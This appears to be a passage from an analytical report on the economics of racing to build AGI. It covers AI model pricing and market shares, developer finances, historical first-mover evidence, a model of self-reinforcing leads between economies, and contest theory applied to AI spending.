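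This undermines the natural-monopoly argument because the second company can spend less than the first. In the example, a follower that paid $100 million for training could cover its costs by charging $11 a job with half the market. The leader could still charge more for the newest model, but only while customers found it noticeably better. How much value the leader could keep therefore depends on how long the delay is and how much customers would pay to avoid it.

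Goldstein and Salib also doubt that the market will tip toward a single developer. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more human writing, so a company with more users might have had an advantage. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer doesn't need customers to train a model this way on, for example, programming exercises with automatic tests. The scarce resource is the engineering effort needed to create good exercises.

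Reinforcement learning seems to make user data less important in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. User data may still matter for work such as running a sales campaign, where the best evidence of success comes from real customers. Designing training exercises also costs money, and a company with high sales has more to spend. Large companies therefore keep a general advantage, even though the shift to reinforcement learning weakens user data as a route to monopoly.

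Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis, so they do not answer that part of Korinek and Vipra's case. They note that the effects of integration are hard to predict. Google's decision to make its own AI chips, for example, gave Nvidia a competitor in a market where it had almost none.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power can be useful. Patents exist because few companies would pay to develop an invention that everyone could copy the next day. If rivals could match a new AI model immediately and at no cost, investors would have little reason to finance it, and the race would lose much of its funding. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin profit margins. Their profits would be large by today's standards but small compared with the economy they had helped to create.

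### Prices, market shares and switching

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) describes two possibilities. In one, customers regard AI models as interchangeable, and prices fall to the cost of running them. In the other, customers prefer particular models for particular work, and developers can charge more than cost. Sales records contain evidence for both.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups, and nearly half of its use is for programming. Azure's customers mostly bought OpenAI's models because few other popular ones were on offer. Neither source covers the millions of people who use ChatGPT or similar products directly.

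Two years after GPT-4-class models appeared in the data, the cheapest one cost about a thousandth of the initial price. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report the same fall in the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of their paper, which uses only the OpenRouter data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the score.

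Prices can fall without reducing profit margins. If the cost of a job falls from $1 to 8 cents and the price falls from $2 to 16 cents, the developer still keeps half of what it charges. Customers have also used the savings to buy better AI. On OpenRouter, the average price stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that customers sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million it produced. Over the same year, the capability of the model that produced the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a combined index of tests.

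Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, can still charge a premium. Open models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same test scores. More than ten companies may offer the same open model, and they change their prices often. A closed model usually keeps its launch price until a successor replaces it.

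Many customers on OpenRouter paid roughly ten times as much for closed models that scored no better on tests than open ones. Open models' share of tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as customers took up a popular closed model from xAI. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in quality, or that customers may distrust open models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or a lack of support.

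Some of that premium pays for higher running costs, since a closed model may be larger than an open one with the same score. The data contain prices but not costs, so they can't show how much of the premium is rent.

Market shares on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic's models had half of all use at their peak early in the year. Google then took the lead with just over 40 percent, and xAI gained rapidly from late August. The ten most popular models in December together had about 60 percent of use, and none of them had existed in February.

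Much of this turnover came from market growth, so it doesn't show that customers lack loyalty. If a company has 50 of a market's 100 customers, and the market doubles with every new customer going elsewhere, the company's share falls to 25 percent even if no customer leaves. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, reports that a new model rarely takes its users from another developer. Fradkin found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it mainly displaced its own predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

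Fradkin also compared that Claude model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Programmers used Claude more, even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60 percent on a programming test, compared with Gemini's 73 percent. The comparison overstates their preference for Claude a little, because Google at first limited how much programmers could use the new Gemini. But it suggests that an AI developer can charge more than a rival without having the best test scores.

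Switching models is technically easy, especially on OpenRouter, where a programmer can do it without signing up with a new supplier. Most firms still rely mainly on one model. In the Azure data, the share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms put more than 90 percent of their use through a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were trying out alternatives. A firm that has tested its software with one model may not want to repeat that work unless switching would save it a lot of money.

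Demirer and colleagues also estimate that a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. Their best estimate comes from daily price differences between companies offering the same model, so some of the extra use comes from customers switching sellers. Use across the whole market would rise less in the short run, but it could rise much more over several years because firms need time to find new uses for cheap AI.

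### What developers earn

Customers still spend very little on AI compared with the wages it might replace. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. That is less than 0.2 percent of the world's annual wage bill.

Anthropic's accounts give the most detailed view of one developer's finances, because the company published them before a planned sale of shares. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

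The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from convertible notes rather than from running the business. These notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, those shares are worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss. The operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without these charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue.

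Much of the revenue goes to the suppliers of computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter. Sacra, an investment research firm, calculates that this spending rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. When several developers compete for scarce chips, part of the value of AI goes to the chips' owners as rent.

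Sacra warns that the computing bill covers work such as training the next model as well as answering customers' requests, so the profit on each request cannot be calculated from the accounts. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it would probably make a large profit for some months, until customers moved to better ones. Part of such a developer's research budget is therefore an ordinary cost of keeping its customers.

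Price cuts have reduced Anthropic's revenue less than the falling cost of AI might suggest. At a 13-fold annual decline, the price of a given capability nearly halves every quarter. If Anthropic had sold its second-quarter customers the same capability at prices falling this fast, it would have lost about $5.5 billion of revenue. According to its filing, it lost about $600 million to lower prices and discounts. Customers received most of the benefit as better models at similar prices, and Anthropic kept its revenue by continuing to improve what it sold.

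Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to model quality, because users disliked several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI's latest was impressive. If so, customers are less attached to a developer than the Azure data suggest. They also have bargaining power. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, provide 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and a customer that spends $2 million a year has good reason to compare prices.

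### Is the windfall a mirage?

Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, argues that competition will pass the gains from AI to the firms that use it, and then to their customers through lower prices. He writes that many AI lab leaders and investors expect the first lab with AGI to collect roughly the whole value of white-collar work, about $30 trillion a year, and he argues that this prize does not exist.

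His most direct evidence is the price of Chinese open models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, cost $0.87 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. On May 31, 2026, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese open models. That ranking suggests open models had gained ground since December, when Demirer and colleagues' data ended.

But it measures use, not revenue. If open models supplied 60 percent of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would earn only 13 percent of the revenue. Graylin compares the best models to supercars in an economy that runs on buses and mopeds. The sellers of expensive models could still earn most of the industry's revenue as long as some customers needed them.

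His other evidence is weaker. He cites a study he co-wrote of 51 successful business uses of AI, in which the most autonomous systems brought a median productivity gain of 71 percent. He says this gain goes to the firm using the AI, not to the lab. But a productivity gain doesn't show how the two divide the money, which depends on what the firm paid. The same study found that 77 percent of the hardest problems involved issues such as poor data and reorganising work. Firms that solve these problems themselves can keep much of the benefit. But an AGI might also be able to solve them, and its developer could then charge for that.

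Graylin also points to Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. Its shares lost more than 80 percent of their value after March 2000, although the internet kept growing. Cisco's revenue kept growing too, and its profits recovered. Cisco is therefore an example of investors paying far too much for a company that did earn money from the internet.

He answers the objection that Anthropic has grown rapidly by saying that AI models have "no moat and no loyalty". A moat is a lasting protection against competitors. He expects revenue driven by novelty and a lack of substitutes to shrink, but so far it has grown. Anthropic's sales were running at $44 billion a year in May 2026, by his figures, and its third-quarter total is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The quarter's slower growth and thinner margins fit his prediction better, but one quarter is too little evidence to settle it.

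Graylin is probably right that no lab will collect $30 trillion a year while several others sell something similar. But if developers kept 2.2 percent of that sum, Nordhaus's historical average, they would earn $660 billion a year. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that income would be worth about $13 trillion. Competition makes the prize smaller and makes it less likely that one company wins all of it, but even a tenth of $13 trillion would justify a great deal of haste.

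The present market may also be a poor guide to AGI because the gap between the best and second-best systems could become more valuable. Suppose one AI can do all of an accounts clerk's job, while another needs a person, paid $60,000 a year, to handle the difficult cases. The first AI's developer can charge up to $60,000 a year more, even if the two AIs get almost the same test scores. Nearly all of today's models need some human help, so this difference rarely affects their prices. The developer would lose this advantage once a competitor's AI could also do the whole job.

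### Developers that use their own AI

All this evidence concerns AI that developers sell. A developer could instead keep its best system to itself and use it to run, for example, its own law firm. This would do little to protect its profits from a rival with an equally good system. If the rival sold its AI to other law firms at $1 a job, those firms would lower their fees, pushing the price of legal work towards $1.

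Keeping the system private is more attractive when nobody else has one as good. Selling access at almost $100 a job could in principle earn the developer nearly as much, but clients would pay different amounts for the same work, and the developer can't easily charge each of them the maximum. Selling access also helps imitators, because it lets them train a smaller model to reproduce the system's answers. Demirer and colleagues describe this technique, called distillation.

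A developer that kept its AGI private could also turn a short lead into longer-lasting income. If the AGI designed a successful drug, the developer could patent it and keep others from copying it for up to 20 years, even if rivals had equally good AGI six months later. The developer could also use early profits to buy land, mines or power stations, which would remain scarce after AI had become cheap. But a company that refused to sell access to its AGI would need its own factories, licences and customers in every industry it entered. Christiano's point that the owner of a better method usually sells or leases it applies here too.

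AI research is an exception, because developers already have the staff and computers for it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. When Claude does this research, Anthropic records the computing as a cost and earns no revenue from it until a better model goes on sale. A company about to pull far ahead of its rivals could therefore report the same loss as one wasting its money.

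## When an early lead lasts and when rivals catch up

A lead is temporary if rivals can catch up faster than the leader can pull away, and self-reinforcing if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. Suppose one company's AI is twice as productive as its rival's. If the rival can copy much of what the leader does, the ratio might fall to 1.4 within a few years and to 1.2 a few years later. If the better AI designs its own successor, the ratio might instead rise to 4 and then to 16. The initial lead is the same in both cases, so its size is a poor guide to how long it will last.

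The strict version of the race argument holds only if the lead reinforces itself, because otherwise the company that comes second can collect much of the prize later.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that companies should be first to enter a new market, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed the reasons for this advice. A pioneer can gain experience or patents that keep its technology ahead, buy up scarce resources, or win customers who later find it costly to switch.

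Latecomers have advantages too. They can use what the pioneer paid to develop and wait until it is clear what works and what customers want. They may also arrive with a new technology, or profit from an established company's reluctance to change. Most of this applies to AI. Even a lab that reserves chips before its rivals do can't stop them from learning from its published methods, and a better training technique can make the lab's expensive older model obsolete.

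Early studies seemed to show that pioneers did well, with an average market share of about 30 percent. But their main database covered only businesses that had survived, and it relied on managers to say whether their own business had been a pioneer. Just over half said it had. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead searched old magazines and books to find out which company had been the first to sell in each of 36 product categories.

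They found that 17 of the 36 pioneers (47 percent) had failed, meaning that the original brand was no longer sold in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, counting failures as zero, and only four still led their market. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years. Remington-Rand, for example, sold the first commercial mainframe in 1951, but IBM entered the market in 1953 and dominated it by 1955.

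Companies that led while a market was first growing quickly did much better than pioneers. Only 8 percent of them failed, and 53 percent were still in first place at the time of Golder and Tellis's study. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer, though the gap was five years in the post-war categories. Golder and Tellis think these companies succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and spent heavily on it. A lead can therefore last for decades, but the company that holds it is often not the one that entered first.

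The study measured market share rather than profit, so a pioneer that led for five years and then left may have made a good return. The 36 categories also weren't a random sample, but Golder and Tellis deliberately included some famous pioneers, which should have made pioneering look better than it was. Later research has not settled the matter. Lieberman now thinks first movers do badly on balance but that being first helps in some circumstances.

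Slow technological change seems to be one of those circumstances. In Golder and Tellis's data, 67 percent of pioneers failed in durable goods such as video recorders, compared with 28 percent in goods such as soap and soft drinks, where technology changed less. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* also found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants benefited strongly from newer technology. Similarly, UCLA Anderson Review reports that the European mobile phone companies that pioneered 2G networks had higher market shares and profits than their rivals, but lost both advantages when 3G arrived.

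AI changes faster than any of these products, so on this evidence its pioneers should be especially vulnerable. The best reason to doubt that the historical pattern will continue is that an AI that can do research might help its owner build the next AI, whereas a 2G network could not help its owner invent 3G.

### How a lead could feed on itself

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time. A large outside shock could still end the lead. The term refers only to a difference in resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether the richer side could turn its extra resources into military or political control.

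His model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how productive each unit of human or AI labour is.
- **Deployment:** how much AI labour the economy actually uses.
- **Hardware:** the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.
- **Capital:** other productive assets, such as factories and machinery.

The leader starts three months to two years ahead. Better technology makes AI useful in more workplaces, so deployment rises, and wider deployment provides data and experience that improve the technology. Better technology and wider deployment both raise income. The leader spends part of the extra income on hardware to deploy more AI, and part on factories and machinery. If investment in factories and machinery is slow, the income gap takes longer to appear, but in the simplest version of the model the delay doesn't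 change whether the lead eventually grows.

Other forces narrow the gaps. The follower copies technology, the leader runs out of workplaces that still need AI, and the follower builds its own data centres. The lead lasts if the feedback is stronger than these forces.

When hardware is plentiful, two equations are enough to work this out:

dT/dt = bD − pT

dD/dt = rT − qD

T is the technology gap and D is the deployment gap. Each is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so a gap of zero means the two are equal, and doubling the gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. b measures how much technology improves when deployment increases, and r measures how much deployment increases when technology improves. On their own, the technology gap would shrink at rate p and the deployment gap at rate q.

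The lead grows if b × r is greater than p × q, even if no AI improves itself. To see why, start with a technology gap of 1. It can sustain a deployment gap of r/q, which can sustain a technology gap of br/(pq). If this new gap is larger than the original 1, the lead widens, and if it is smaller, the lead fades.

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. They are illustrations, not measurements.

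| Case | b × r | p × q | Lead, if hardware is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Fades |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Grows |
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Grows |

In the scaling wall case, extra resources stop improving AI much, and rivals soon catch up. In the development flywheel case, the leader learns so much from using AI that it pulls away even though rivals copy quickly. In the stable gap case, the leader runs short of hardware, which explains the case's place in the table even though its name suggests a lead that doesn't grow.

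When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI than its chips can run, so its lead also depends on m, the speed at which income buys new hardware. Let s be the rate at which a hardware gap shrinks on its own. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead now grows if b × m is greater than p × (s − m). For the stable gap, b × m is 0.01 and p × (s − m) is 0.015, so the lead fades, but slowly enough that it would feel permanent to the people living through it. A twofold lead would take about 30 years to shrink to 1.4.

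For the development flywheel, the figures are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead still grows when chips are scarce. A twofold lead becomes fourfold in about four and a half years. Scarce hardware can thus protect a leader rich enough to keep buying more of it. In a shorter account of the model, Sytsma points out that this can happen even if the technology spreads fairly freely. Both sides may know how to build the same AI, but the richer side can run many more copies.

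If better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying helps the follower, the technology gap grows on its own and p becomes negative. Then p × q is below zero, while b × r can't be, so the leader always pulls away, however weak the effect is and however quickly everything else spreads.

That result depends partly on assuming constant rates. A follower that is further behind may catch up faster because it has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that, if so, a lead that grows without limit in the model could instead settle at a very large but finite size.

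### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, for 20 simulated years each. In about 20 percent of runs, the two economies converged. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

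To go from equal income to a hundred times the follower's in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending.

These percentages are shares of the assumptions Sytsma sampled, not probabilities of real outcomes. The most important assumption is whether AI research reinforces itself. Sytsma drew its value evenly between −0.30 and +0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs began with self-reinforcing research and were bound to diverge.

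Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included self-reinforcing research. About 78 percent of runs with self-reinforcing research reached that gap within 20 years, compared with only 5 or 6 percent of runs without it. More than half of the runs without it converged. The headline figures are therefore of little relevance to anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development.

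The upper limit of 0.50 is also somewhat doubtful. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, or 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, adding three times the present rate. He also assumes that half of this improvement would matter for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's advantage would survive copying. Multiplying 1.4 by 3, by a half and by a quarter gives about 0.5. If only a tenth of the advantage survived copying, the result would be about 0.2.

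Another problem is that this estimate describes a fixed advantage in speed, but the model multiplies that advantage by the current technology gap. Small leads therefore grow more slowly in the simulations than the estimate implies, and large leads grow much faster.

The values for learning from deployment and for the effect of technology on deployment are even less well supported. Sytsma had no evidence to narrow the range, so he let both vary between 0 and 1. He also assumed that AGI works reliably and does what its operators want, but a leader whose AGI caused a disaster could lose its advantage very quickly.

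### When the follower acts late

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited to act until the leader was five times as rich. He simulated two policies. The first, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build data centres. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to discourage other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

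| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing AI research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works much better when the lead comes from investment and deployment, because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. When AI research reinforces itself, denial slows the leader's use of its advantage but usually leaves the source of that advantage intact. Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing research and 6.9 years without it. The results without self-reinforcing research come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

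Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing research, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began early, but only 12 percent of the time if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. It fits the other runs less well, because switching from weak to strong denial raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent even after the follower had waited.

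It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions. It would have to control something the leader could not easily replace, such as a rare mineral or a chipmaking machine. A follower that expects to lose this leverage has a reason to act before it knows whether the lead would fade on its own.

### How far behind rivals are

So far, rivals have caught up with each leading AI model within months. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

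The leading American companies are even closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 159, 157 and 156 on the index. The margins of error are several points wide, so these scores don't show which company was ahead.

Open models were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. In the first five months of 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening of the gap.

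The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about flat-pack furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills and thought it was shrinking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

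How far behind a rival appears depends partly on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used private tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. The model did worse than DeepSeek's own report had suggested.

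Impressions of a model's ability can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot claimed that it was comparable to the best American models (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). American and British government evaluators then tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, including how well it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

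Three months earlier, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7 percent in Stanford's annual AI Index. Both findings can be right, because two models may be almost equal on common tasks and far apart on the hardest ones, which may matter most for research.

None of these lags suggests that the American lead keeps growing, but Chinese developers have not closed the gap either. They have caught up with one American model after another, but each time American developers already had a better one. If that pattern continued until AGI, the leader would be the only one to have it for perhaps half a year. Whether that would be long enough to secure a lasting advantage depends mostly on how much AGI could speed up AI research in that time.

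A follower can also fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same. If progress becomes three times as fast and the follower stays six months behind, it is behind by what used to be 18 months of progress. Outsiders can also measure only the models they have access to, so a company that kept its best system for its own researchers could be further ahead than any of these comparisons suggest.

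### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Recent evidence on whether an early lead lasts is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures how much of the work Claude led, not how much faster the company made progress. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. Any help from Claude with the remaining work would add to that speedup.

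METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the speed of AI progress directly in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), using OpenAI's records of how well its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Prediction error, or loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would have suggested a slowdown.

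This is the strongest sign that something has changed, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. More computing power, better data or good ideas from human researchers could have contributed. Also, if loss falls seven times faster, that doesn't necessarily mean the model gets better at useful work seven times faster.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether AI can come up with new research ideas. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent.

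These findings are compatible if AI already does much of the programming and experimentation while people still supply the best ideas. Research would then speed up, but the shortage of good ideas would limit the gain. That limit could disappear quickly, since the systems in all three findings were improving month to month.

Faster research also doesn't by itself create a lasting lead. If every lab's research becomes three times as fast, the order of the labs may stay the same, and the follower's lag in months could even shrink. A lead reinforces itself only if AI helps the leader more than it helps everyone else. A rival can rent the leader's public model or download an open one that is a few months older. The leader's extra advantage comes from its unreleased models and from having more chips to run them. None of the three studies measured that advantage, although it determines whether p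 is negative in Sytsma's model.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

According to Sytsma's summary, Tom Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) argues that a country could become dominant through faster economic growth alone. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and AGI makes its economy grow by 30 percent a year, while other economies grow by 3 percent. It would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about five years, and 97 percent of world output after 20.

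This result depends on the other countries' growth staying at 3 percent throughout. If they also reached 30 percent growth five years after the leader, the leader's share would rise from 25 to about 52 percent and then stop rising. If the delay were seven months, the average lag of Chinese models, its share would rise only to about 28 percent, a valuable gain but far from dominance.

Accelerating growth makes short delays more important. Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, as in the models where output becomes infinite on a definite date. Two countries start at the same size and follow this path, but one starts seven months later. When the leader is seven months from its date of infinite output, it is twice as rich as the follower, and when it is one month away, it is eight times as rich. Shortages of power stations, minerals or something else would eventually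 stop the acceleration, and the size of the final lead would depend on how soon that happened.

The main reply to Davidson's argument is that countries would also need to put AGI to work. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to be the first with AGI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* similarly argues that using AI widely in factories, transport and public services matters more than having slightly better models, and that China may be years ahead in doing so.

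In Sytsma's model, technology and deployment multiply each other. If one country's technology is twice as good but the other has three times as much AI labour at work, the second country gets about 50 percent more out of AI. It also learns more from use, which helps it improve its technology.

Wide deployment doesn't guarantee that leads fade, however. The same learning drives the development flywheel, so a country that got far enough ahead in using AI could also become impossible to catch. The argument is also more convincing for today's AI than for AGI. AGI could itself do much of the work of reorganising companies, though power lines, permits and new machinery would still take time.

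oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian institute for international affairs, draws a distinction between the two largest powers and everyone else. It regards the contest between the United States and China as one in which coming first really is decisive. Other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the best models themselves, because open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. The institute calls this the great equaliser "for now". It would stop working if the leading developers of open models no longer released them, or if a few months' delay came to mean a much larger difference in ability.

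## How a prize for coming first drives spending

Even a temporary lead can be worth competing for. If the first company to build AGI would earn a few trillion dollars more than the second, each company has a reason to outspend its rivals. Economists model such rivalry as a contest, a game in which rivals spend money to raise their chance of winning a prize and never get that money back. The basic models leave out the risk of disaster. Gan and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add it in *Racing to Ruin*.

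### When each dollar buys a better chance

The best-known contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock and works like a raffle, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose four companies compete for $10 trillion, and each spends $1 trillion. Each has a 25 percent chance of winning, worth $2.5 trillion, so it expects a profit of $1.5 trillion. If one company doubles its spending, its chance rises to 40 percent and its expected profit to $2 trillion. The others then have the same reason to spend more. Once all four spend $2 trillion, each is back at 25 percent and expects a profit of only $0.5 trillion.

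Each company raises its spending until one more dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. Corchón derives the amount in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field. With n equal rivals and a prize V, each spends (n−1)V/n². If four companies compete for $10 trillion, each spends $1.875 trillion, for a total of $7.5 trillion, and expects a profit of $0.625 trillion. If all four could agree to spend a tenth as much, they would have the same chances of winning, and each would expect a profit of $2.3 trillion. But a company that cut its spending alone would expect a smaller profit than before.

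| Equal rivals for a $10 trillion prize | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 4 | $1.875 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $0.625 trillion |
| 10 | $0.9 trillion | $9 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

These amounts also depend on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning, called contest sensitivity. If a company must spend four times as much to double its weight in the raffle, the four companies together spend $3.75 trillion, half the earlier total. If only luck or talent determined the winner, they would spend nothing.

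Weaker companies may stay out of the race. By Corchón's formula, a company whose costs are 20 percent higher than those of three equal rivals has a 14 percent chance of winning, compared with 25 percent if its costs matched theirs. If its costs are 50 percent higher, it does best not to compete.

Corchón points out that the same mathematics applies when rivals divide a prize in proportion to their spending instead of one winner taking it all. Four companies sharing $10 trillion in this way would still spend $1.875 trillion each. AI companies could therefore spend enormous sums without believing that only one of them will survive. Spending falls if part of the prize is guaranteed. If each company were sure of $1.25 trillion whatever it spent, only the other $5 trillion would be at stake, and each would spend about $0.94 trillion.

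### When the highest spender wins outright

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays what they bid, and the highest bidder is certain to win. A race to AGI would work this way if the company with the largest training budget always built it first. No fixed level of spending is stable. If all four companies spent $2 trillion, any of them could win by spending a dollar more. If one was clearly going to outspend the rest, the others would do better to spend nothing, and the leader could then cut its own budget.

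Each rival therefore has to be unpredictable, as Hillman and Samet (1987) showed in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. In their symmetric equilibrium, when n companies compete for a prize worth V, each spends no more than x with probability (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). With four companies and a $10 trillion prize, each spends less than $1.25 trillion half the time, but more than $7.3 trillion one time in ten. The average is $2.5 trillion each, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth, on average, and expect no profit. Two companies would also spend $10 trillion between them, at an average of $5 trillion each. Real companies don't set their budgets at random, but they have to set them without knowing exactly what their rivals will spend.

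Hillman and Samet find that rivals spend less than the prize on average if they dislike risk. The same can happen if taking part requires a large minimum outlay, as building a leading AI model does.

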